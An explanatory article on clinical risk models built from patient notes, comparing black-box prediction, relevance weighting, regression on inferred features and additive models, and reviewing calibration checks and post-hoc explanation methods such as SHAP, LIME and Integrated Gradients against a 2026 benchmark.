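# Inherently interpretable and post-hoc explained models for clinical risk prediction: what each design gives a clinician

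## Clinical risk models and four ways to build them from patient notes

A clinical risk model uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of a specific outcome within a set time, such as death within 30 days. Some models instead estimate the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed disease. Both kinds of estimate are meant to help clinicians decide whether to admit a patient, order a scan or start a treatment.

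CURB65, a score for pneumonia, is a familiar example. A hospital doctor gives the patient one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, puts the risk of death below 3% for a score of 0 or 1, between 3% and 15% for a score of 2, and above 15% for a score of 3 or more. It advises doctors to consider sending the lowest group home and keeping the highest in hospital, using the score together with their own judgement. The score is based on data from 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003) used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find which facts predicted death within 30 days, and reported mortality of 0.7% at a score of 0 and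 57% at a score of 5. Mortality rose unevenly between those scores (3.2% at 1, 3% at 2, 17% at 3), so an extra point matters far more at some scores than at others. But a doctor can add up the points mentally and see which items contributed to the total.

### Why models read notes

Age, urea, breathing rate and blood pressure are usually in the structured fields of an electronic record, where a computer can read them directly. Confusion, like many other facts, is more likely to appear in typed notes. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, annotators read the notes of 1,646 patients and found at least one social circumstance, such as living alone, for 1,621 of them, while the diagnosis codes recorded one for 46.

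Clinicians often have too many notes to read in the time available. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file for patients arriving at the emergency departments of one American health system. The median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006, and 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. By then, nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes to read each patient's notes, examine the patient, and arrange tests and treatment. Much of the text is also redundant, which *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* attributes to templates and copy-and-paste.

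Researchers who build models from notes mostly work with MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 critical-care admissions between 2001 and 2012, according to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) described its successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. *M3* reports that MIMIC-IV has since grown to about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospitalisations.

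### Log odds and the measures of accuracy

If a model added probabilities directly, two findings that each raised a patient's risk by 60 percentage points would push it past 100%. Models that add up contributions therefore work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A risk of 50% has log odds of 0. A risk of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and log odds of −1.39. Adding 1 gives −0.39, which is a risk of about 40%. Adding 1 to the log odds of a 90% risk raises the risk only to 96%, so a reader needs to know the patient's starting risk to convert a contribution into percentage points. In the regressions behind CURB65, being 65 or over multiplied the odds of death by 3.5, which is the same as adding 1.25 to the log odds.

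Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks patients with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest risk to lowest, and the two who have the outcome come first and fourth. Pairing each of these two with each of the eight other patients gives 16 pairs. The first-ranked patient outranks all eight patients without the outcome and the fourth-ranked patient outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.88.

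The AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on the patients a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. In the same list, precision is 1/1 at the first true case and 2/4 at the second, and a common way of computing the area averages the two, giving 0.75. Many researchers prefer this measure when the outcome is rare. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* gives typical reasons: the AUC-PR penalises false alarms more heavily, and a random classifier scores the base rate, which is a useful baseline.

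The preference for AUC-PR when outcomes are rare is disputed. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that AUC-PR is not generally the better measure for rare outcomes and can favour improvements in groups where the outcome is more common. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that it ignores patients whom a model correctly does not flag, who matter in medicine. AUC-PR also means little without the base rate, since a value of 0.4 would be poor for an outcome that half of patients have but impressive for one that 2% have.

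AUROC and AUC-PR don't measure whether the predicted percentages are right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of 100 patients given a risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had a good AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC or AUC-PR, but it would steer even the women at highest risk away from the surgery they need. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version of this guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists a calibration plot among the essentials to report, along with the AUROC and a measure of whether decisions improve.

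Leakage can make a model look better than it is on all of these measures. It occurs when the input includes information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction, or that already reveals the answer. For example, a model can easily predict a diagnosis from a discharge summary that names it.

### One invented patient and four designs

An invented patient helps to compare the designs. She is in intensive care and short of breath, and the outcome to predict is pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that often results from a failing heart. The base rate among patients like her is 20%, so her log odds before any evidence from her notes are −1.39. The notes hold three relevant snippets: "ejection fraction 25%", "new leg swelling" and "lungs clear on X-ray". An ejection fraction of 25% means her heart pushes out a quarter of the blood in its main chamber at each beat,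 while a healthy heart pushes out more than half. The weak heart and the swelling point towards pulmonary edema, and the X-ray points away from it. All numbers about her, here and later, are illustrative.

In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) sorted methods for predicting risk from patient notes into four designs. The designs differ in what comes between the note and the predicted risk, how the model combines the pieces, and what number the user sees.

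| Design | Between note and risk | How the pieces combine | Number the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Nothing a person can read | Inside the language model | The risk alone |
| Relevance weighting | Sentences copied from the notes | Weighted average, then a classifier | A positive weight for each sentence |
| Logistic regression on inferred features | Answers to fixed questions | Each answer times its coefficient, summed | A positive or negative coefficient for each question, the same for all patients |
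| Additive model | Short pieces of text, scored one at a time | Scores summed or averaged, then added to a starting value | A positive or negative score for each piece, specific to the patient |

In direct prediction, a language model converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a person cannot interpret, and a final layer converts the embedding into a probability. The invented patient's clinician would see only a percentage, with nothing about her heart, legs or X-ray. Such a model is called a black box because its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

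Relevance weighting splits the notes into sentences. The model computes an embedding of each sentence and gives it a positive relevance weight, with the weights summing to one. A classifier then predicts risk from the weighted average of the embeddings. The clinician sees the sentences from the patient's notes, each with its weight. Because every weight is positive, "ejection fraction 25%" and "lungs clear on X-ray" could have the same weight even though one raises the predicted risk and the other lowers it.

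For logistic regression on inferred features, somebody has to write the questions beforehand, for example "Does the patient have heart failure?" A language model answers every question for every patient, and each answer, coded as a number, is an inferred feature. The regression then works out

log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the answers and the b's are coefficients that training has fixed. A positive coefficient means that a "yes" raises the risk. If nobody thought to ask about leg swelling, the invented patient's swollen legs do not enter the sum at all.

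The additive model puts fewer limits on the wording of its inputs. A language model reads the notes and copies or writes short evidence snippets for or against a diagnosis. A second model scores each snippet separately, and this score, called a vote, is a positive or negative amount of log odds. For the invented patient, the model would start at −1.39, add the combined votes and convert the result back into a percentage. The ejection fraction would probably get a positive vote and the clear X-ray a negative one. The vote depends on the snippet's wording, so "leg swelling since starting amlodipine" (a blood-pressure drug that can cause it) may get a different vote from "new leg swelling". Some additive models score whole sections of a note, or structured measurements, instead of snippets.

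When a later step relies on text written by a language model, that text may contain hallucinations, which are statements the source note does not support. The regression would treat a wrong "yes" to a question about heart failure the same as a correct one, and the additive model would score an invented snippet like any other.

### Explanations: faithful or plausible, one patient or the whole model

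An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it agrees with clinical expectation. It can easily be one without the other. Suppose a model gives the invented patient a high risk because her notes came from a cardiac ward, but the screen shows "ejection fraction 25%" as the reason. Cardiologists would find that explanation plausible, but it would be false. Or suppose an additive model shows "new leg swelling" as lowering the risk. That looks wrong to a doctor, but if the model included that negative contribution in its sum, the display is faithful and has exposed something odd in the model.

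Plausibility and faithfulness also need different tests. Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible, and McInerney and colleagues asked the clinicians in their study whether each snippet's effect on the risk fitted their intuition. Their answers could not show whether an explanation was faithful, because testing that requires access to the model, either to redo the calculation or to change the input and watch the output. In *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial covering 97 studies of explanation methods in medicine, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) found that only a minority reported any validation involving clinicians.

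Explanations also differ in scope. A regression coefficient shows how a "yes" to the heart-failure question affects the prediction for every patient, and a hospital can inspect it before using the model. A vote shows only how "new leg swelling" affected one patient's prediction, and even a thousand votes would not fully show how the model treats swelling. CURB65 is small enough to provide both kinds of explanation, because the full rule and the patient's sum each fit on a card.

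### What "inherently interpretable" means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's prediction that a separate method produces after the model is trained. The usual criticism is that nothing guarantees the explanation is faithful to the model. An inherently interpretable model is supposed to need no separate explanation, but there is much less agreement about what "inherently interpretable" means.

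Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that inherent (or "ante-hoc") interpretability has too many meanings, and that models lie on a spectrum where their position depends on who is looking. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a chain of yes-or-no questions, is transparent at any size, but nobody can take in a very large one. A linear model with only a few terms is no help if the terms are embeddings. They also argue that the boundary between ante-hoc and post-hoc interpretability is blurred. A counterfactual, which states a small change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction, usually comes from a separate algorithm after training but is still true of the model, though only for that one case.

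Other papers define inherent interpretability differently. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reserves "inherently" for models that are readable without special measures. It excludes models whose designers built in a readable layer, though it notes that some authors include them. By that definition, a system in which a language model writes snippets for an additive model would probably not qualify. Yet *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the label to language models themselves. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand" the relevant parts of a model, and adds that its definitions do not guarantee fidelity.

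Sokol and Vogt are right that transparency does not ensure that anyone understands a model. From here on, an inherently interpretable model means one in which the quantities shown to the user are the ones that produce the prediction, whether or not the user understands them. McInerney and colleagues, who call interpretability "famously ambiguous", make a similar choice and settle for an explicit measure of what each piece of evidence contributes. Users can check whether a model meets this definition by redoing the sum from the numbers on the screen and comparing the result with the stated risk.

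Even in this sense, some models are more interpretable than others. With logistic regression on inferred features, a clinician can reproduce the risk exactly from the answers and coefficients, but cannot see from them why the language model answered "yes". An additive model's votes also reproduce the risk, but do not show how the network set each vote. Relevance weights are part of the risk calculation, but a clinician cannot finish it by hand because the weights are applied to embeddings.

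## A fine-tuned language model that gives only a risk

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, built a model that predicts directly from the notes in MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a general language model with 120 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on examples of this task. The model takes a question in plain English along with the notes, so it can estimate the chance of death, dialysis or a positive sputum culture, whereas clinical models usually predict one fixed outcome.

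### How old notes become questions and answers

For each of 702 hospital admissions, the researchers put the patient's notes in time order and picked a random moment before discharge. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to generate yes-or-no questions about what might happen during the rest of the stay, using only the notes from before that moment. In a separate step, they used the model to answer the questions from only the later notes, including any discharge summary. They discarded questions that the later notes could not settle, which left about ten per admission.

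They illustrate this with an invented case of severe pneumonia. At 48 hours the patient's blood oxygen is still low despite extra oxygen, and the question is whether the patient will need a breathing tube and a ventilator. Later notes record that doctors intubated the patient after a bad night, so the answer is yes.

This procedure needs no hand labelling, and the time cutoff guards against leakage by keeping the discharge summary out of the model's input. But the answers depend on the accuracy of the notes and of Gemini's interpretation of them. If Gemini mistakes an old transfusion for a new one, the model is trained or tested on a wrong answer. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge such errors and call for stricter audits. The final set has 6,900 questions, and the answer to a quarter of them is yes. The researchers kept 500 for testing, all from patients who do not appear in the training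 questions.

### How the tuning works

The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. For each training question, the model received up to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions and notes. If the record was too long, the oldest notes were dropped. The model then made four attempts at the question, each with written reasoning and a probability. Each probability p received a log score of ln p if the event happened and ln(1−p) if it did not. A training algorithm called GRPO then adjusted the added parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely.

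The log score is highest on average when a model gives the true probability. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a model that gives 30% scores −0.61 on average, one that gives 10% scores −0.76, and one that gives 50% scores −0.69. Confident mistakes score lowest. For example, a model that gives 1% scores −4.6 if the event happens.

### Accuracy and calibration

The results also include the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE), and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The ECE is calculated by sorting predictions into bands by probability and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency across the bands.

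| Model | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 24.8% for every question | −0.589 | 0.200 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b before tuning | −0.586 | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | −0.464 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b after tuning | −0.459 | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |

Before tuning, the model could rank patients by risk to some extent, but its probabilities were hardly better than assigning every patient the base rate. Tuning improved the ranking and cut the average calibration gap from about 13 percentage points to 4.

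The tuned model's lead over GPT-5, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, is too small to mean much. The published figures imply that the answer was yes for 137 of the 500 test questions. Among the 50 questions with the highest predicted risks from each model, the answer was yes for 42 with the tuned model, 41 with GPT-5 and 32 with the untuned model. The test questions also come from only about 50 admissions, so they are far from independent. OpenAI has not disclosed what text it trained either model on, so MIMIC-III may already have been in the training data for both. The database's terms also restrict the tuned model to research.

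### NYUTron and its successors

Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University had already tried direct prediction in a working hospital system. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) describes their model, NYUTron, which has 109 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained it on 7.25 million notes from four hospitals by hiding words for it to fill in, then fine-tuned it to predict from the discharge note whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

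From January to April 2022, NYUTron scored discharge notes as doctors signed them, without affecting care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days, and the model flagged 2,692 of those. Its AUROC was 0.787. Only a fifth of the flagged discharges were followed by a readmission, so the model must have flagged about 13,000, or 45% of the total.

Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that the model had correctly predicted. They judged 27 preventable. Another 39 were planned, and the model had given planned readmissions an average risk of 82%, against 32% for unplanned ones. The model therefore tended to give its highest risks to patients whose return was already arranged. A warning about these patients is of little use, but ranking them highly still raises the AUROC.

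Later studies differ on how much hospitals gain from training their own models. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, which was trained on 80 billion tokens of clinical text as well as web text. After fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter version beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, and it also worked in an outside health system. *ClinicRealm* (2024) found that general models such as DeepSeek-R1, without tuning, beat older fine-tuned clinical models at predicting death and readmission from notes. The two results are compatible because the clinical models that did worse in *ClinicRealm* were of NYUTron's generation. GPT-5's near tie with the tuned gpt-oss-120b also suggests that a strong general model can perform well without tuning.

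### What the clinician receives

A model of this kind would give the invented patient's clinician a single figure, such as a 30% risk of pulmonary edema, with no intermediate quantity to inspect. NYUTron computes its figure from an embedding, while the tuned gpt-oss-120b writes its figure as text, along with some reasoning. But the log score rewards only the number, so nothing in the training makes that reasoning faithful.

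### Checks that need only inputs and outputs

A hospital can still learn a lot about such a model by comparing its predicted risks with what happened to patients. The basic check is calibration by risk band. If the model gives 200 patients a risk of 30% each, about 60 should have the outcome. If 90 do, the observed rate is 45% and the model understates risk in that band. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true risk were 30%, the count would fall between 47 and 73 about 95% of the time. In a band of only 20 patients, 9 outcomes instead of 6 would also be a rate of 45%, but could easily be due to chance. Once the hospital is sure of the error, it can correct the displayed risk without knowing the cause.

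Fine-tuned language models can be very well calibrated. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of about half a percentage point for readmission in MIMIC-IV, using a model whose input is structured records converted to text. Some of the models it was compared with were better calibrated for death.

A risk band can also look well calibrated because two errors cancel out. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients are all given a 30% risk. If 45 of the older patients and 15 of the younger ones have the outcome, the total is 60 of 200, or exactly 30%. Hospitals therefore need results by subgroup and by site. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a readmission model built from NYUTron's weights and fine-tuned on admission notes from four hospitals in one system.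 The AUROC was 0.736 overall but 0.648 for patients over 60. At the hospital with the fewest notes, it was 0.512, hardly better than guessing, and the ECE was 0.42. Fine-tuning on that hospital's own notes halved the calibration error but raised the AUROC only to 0.572, which is still poor.

Test patients should come from a later period than the training patients, as results from the same hospital show. When Rahman and colleagues tested the model on randomly chosen notes from the training years, its AUROC was 0.709, and the problem was barely visible. NYUTron's AUROC fell from 0.841 on a random sample to 0.802 on later patients, and a little further in live use. Turtel and colleagues tested on different patients from the same hospital and database used for training, so their 0.799 is probably higher than the model would score elsewhere.

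The last check before use is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its predictions. NYUTron's 2022 run was one. If clinicians saw a high risk and acted on it, they might prevent the outcome, and a correct warning would then look like a false alarm. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts on site.

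The choice of outcome needs the same scrutiny. *The silent trial* tested a model for blocked kidneys in children and counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery. The decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Many of the questions built from MIMIC-III have the same weakness, because they are about whether doctors will start a drug or a procedure. A model could answer them accurately by learning one hospital's habits.

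### A wrong reason behind one patient's number

A model can pass all of these checks and still give a particular patient a risk for the wrong reason. Suppose the invented patient's record is so long that the 16,000-token limit cuts off an old note containing her ejection fraction. The model gives her a 30% risk based on her other notes. Of the 200 patients given a 30% risk, 60 have the outcome, and the results by age, site and period all look fine. None of these results show that the model left out her ejection fraction, the most important fact about her heart.

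Someone with access to the model could delete the sentence about her ejection fraction and run the model again several times, since its output can vary between runs. If the risk stayed the same, the sentence probably made no difference. SHAP, a common post-hoc method, automates a version of this test. But someone has to suspect a problem with this patient first, and a risk of 30% looks too ordinary to raise suspicion.

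### Is validated accuracy enough?

Some philosophers and doctors argue that a hospital needs only good validation to use a model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this case before arguing against it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, yet patients benefited from both. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, which trials later proved wrong. If a black box detects more disease than an interpretable model, choosing the interpretable one means missing some patients who could have been treated. On this view, a model should be tested like a drug, ideally in randomised trials.

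The argument is right that an explanation cannot make up for a model's inaccuracy, but its comparison with drugs is weaker. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that a drug's effect usually carries over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, then could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. In Rahman and colleagues' study, predictions at one of the four hospitals were close to guessing, which also supports Grote's point. But this is a reason to validate models in more places, and supporters of validation could agree with it.

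Grote's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that good average performance may not show whether the model is reliable for one patient, and a clinician who doesn't know what the model relied on can't tell when to overrule it. Drug trials also yield averages, as Grote acknowledges, and doctors adjust them for each patient. When a black-box model gives a risk, though, they don't know whether it already includes that adjustment. The clinician treating the invented patient sees a risk of 30% and knows that the patient's ejection fraction is 25%. If the model used the ejection fraction, the clinician should keep the 30%. If it didn't, and a weak heart adds 1.5 to the log odds, the patient's risk is about 66%. The clinician can't determine from validation results which figure to use.

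Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy does not by itself improve patients' health, because clinicians may ignore or misread a number they don't understand. A less accurate model that they understand might therefore help more patients. This is only a possibility, and it needs testing in the same kind of trial. Jiang and colleagues concluded that only randomised trials could ultimately validate NYUTron's approach.

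How much the missing reasons matter depends on how the model is used. A hospital with enough staff to phone 50 discharged patients a week needs a good ranking, and validation can establish whether the model provides one. Reasons matter more to the doctor deciding whether to treat the invented patient for pulmonary edema, who, unlike the staff making calls, has to reconcile a percentage with a scan result.

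## Explanations added afterwards: a 2026 benchmark on hospital records

When a black-box model outputs only a risk, a post-hoc explanation method can estimate how much each part of the patient's record contributed to it. The result is usually a list of inputs, each with a score called an attribution. The best-known methods are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

Attribution is hard because findings can act together. Suppose a black box predicts a 60% risk of pulmonary edema for the invented patient, but 20% if her ejection fraction, her leg swelling, or both are removed from the record. Removing either finding alone lowers the risk by 40 points, so testing them one at a time would credit them with 80 points in total, though the two together add only 40. Adding each one separately to a record that lacks both would give neither any credit, because neither changes the risk on its own.

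### How SHAP divides the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The rule adds the findings in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Here, whichever finding comes first adds nothing and the second adds 40 percentage points, so the ejection fraction and the swelling average 20 points each. Adding both to the starting 20% gives the model's 60%.

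For n findings, the score of finding i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the model's risk when it has only the findings in the set S, |S| is the number of findings in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The second bracket is what finding i adds to that set. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the findings in S come before i. With two findings both shares are ½, so the swelling gets ½ × (20 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 20), or 20 points.

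Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of scoring has three properties together: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation, because thirty findings form more than a billion sets. Kernel SHAP, a version that works on any black box, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

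Even exact SHAP scores are easy to misread. If the patient's doctor learns that amlodipine caused the swelling, the doctor might subtract the swelling's 20 points and estimate the risk at 40%. But the model would predict 20% without the swelling, because it responds only to the combination.

### LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient-weighted attention

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's data. In the version for text described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), LIME deletes random sets of words, records the black box's output for each altered text, and gives more weight to texts closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that uses only a few words, and that model's coefficients are the explanation.

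The invented patient's record has four versions, with risks of 20%, 20%, 20% and 60%. If LIME weights them equally, each finding gets 20 points, but the fitted model predicts 50% for her instead of 60%. If LIME halves a version's weight for each finding deleted from it, each finding gets about 27 points and the fitted model predicts 56%. No linear model fits all four versions exactly, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this type may not exist when the black box is strongly non-linear near the patient. Lundberg and Lee found one set of weights for which the regression produces the SHAP scores, but LIME normally uses different weights.

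Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of the network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradients at the patient's own values can mislead, because once a risk has levelled off it no longer responds to the input that raised it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a neutral baseline and move in a straight line to the patient's values:

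IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x the patient's record, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the distance covered from x′ to x. The method averages each input's gradient along the line between them and multiplies that average by the input's change from baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

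Gradient-weighted attention applies only to networks with attention layers, such as the transformers behind language models. Attention weights set how much each word or code draws on the others, and researchers dispute whether the weights explain anything on their own. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proposed a method that uses gradients to work out how much the attention in each layer mattered to a particular prediction, then combines the layers to give each input a score. The method drops negative contributions, so an explanation of the patient's high risk would not show that her clear X-ray had counted against it.

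### What the benchmark tested

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six explanation methods using PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical models. They used MIMIC-IV records to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each of these three tasks, they trained three models: a transformer, StageNet (a recurrent network, which processes a patient's events in sequence), and StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer). They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen patients per task.

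Besides the four methods above, the benchmark included DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT is similar to Integrated Gradients but faster, and compares the patient with a baseline layer by layer. GIM adjusts the gradients to account for how attention layers compensate when an input changes. For comparison, the benchmark also included a method that highlighted inputs at random.

The researchers scored the explanations with two deletion tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability after deleting the inputs that a method ranks as important, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting the inputs ranked as unimportant, and it should be small. If a 60% risk falls to 25% without the important inputs and to 55% without the others, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. Comprehensiveness can also be negative. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explains that this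 means the predicted probability rose when the inputs that supposedly supported it were deleted.

To rank the methods, Fan and colleagues multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.33 in this example. They then counted the model-task pairs in which one method scored higher than another.

| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat SHAP | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
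| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention has only six pairs because StageNet has no attention layer. It did best on all of them except the transformer that predicted length of stay. That model's accuracy was only 24%, compared with about 58% for the other two, so its predictions may have had little in them to explain.

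LIME did better than random highlighting in six of nine pairs and worse in three. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that LIME's rankings were informative. Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 altered records per patient, and more might have helped but would have taken longer. All nine pairs also use data from the same hospital, and counting wins does not show their size.

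### How long the explanations take

Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which works out to roughly three hours. They call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible and recommend against using either for deep clinical models.

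That is reasonable for a hospital auditing every patient, but 300 hours for 137,778 patients is only about 8 seconds each, and a doctor asking about one patient could wait that long. SHAP and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital that buys a closed model may have no alternative to them. On these results, SHAP would be a better choice than LIME.

### Limits of the deletion tests

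Deleting entries can create a record that no real patient could have. A record with a diabetes code but no glucose result is unlike almost any real admission, and the model's risk estimate may change simply because its training data contained no such record. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason for not relying on deletion tests. They could not find an empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a faulty model or explanation.

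The tests also don't measure how a method divides credit among findings. In the invented patient's case, deleting either the ejection fraction or the swelling alone lowers the risk to 20%, so an explanation that gave all the credit to one of them would score as well on comprehensiveness as one that split it.

The benchmark's data were diagnosis codes and laboratory events, and Fan and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to clinical notes. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on notes in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They fine-tuned a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's ten top-ranked words one by one. Deleting the first one or two usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, while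 deleting words after the third or fourth made little difference. Deleting random words had a weaker effect than deleting LIME's top-ranked words.

LIME therefore found some words that mattered, but a doctor reading all ten would take most of them too seriously. The lists also often included "no", "and" and "Your". The word "no" may well have mattered to the model, since "no fever" and "fever" are opposites, but on its own it doesn't show what the patient didn't have.

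In another test, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a woman with chest pain and had LIME make 500 altered versions. For 86 of them, including some that were close to nonsense, the model predicted more than a 75% chance of a long stay. LIME builds its explanation from the model's predictions for texts like these. The example is a somewhat unfair test of the model, though, because the model's training summaries all described patients with kidney stones.

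### Why two methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 study, 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The study also compared six explanation methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

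Agreement between explanation methods varies widely across studies of clinical models. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared three methods and found a correlation of at most 0.11 between any two. One of the three measures how much an input matters to accuracy across all patients, so some disagreement was to be expected. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both put ejection fraction, diabetes and age in the top three.

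*GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement mainly to interactions and correlations between inputs. In a simple example of an interaction from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley scores give each input half. The researchers admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

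When inputs are correlated, an explanation can change depending on how the method fills in a missing input. Suppose a model gives a 50% risk to patients with a weak heart and 10% to everyone else, and ignores leg swelling. Half of all patients have both findings and the other half have neither. The average risk is 30%, so a patient with both findings is 20 percentage points above average, and SHAP divides those points between the findings. One version of SHAP fills in a missing finding from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the rest of the record, and gives the weak heart 20 points and the swelling none. Another version fills it in from patients who match on the remaining findings. Swelling then implies a weak heart, so each finding gets 10 points.

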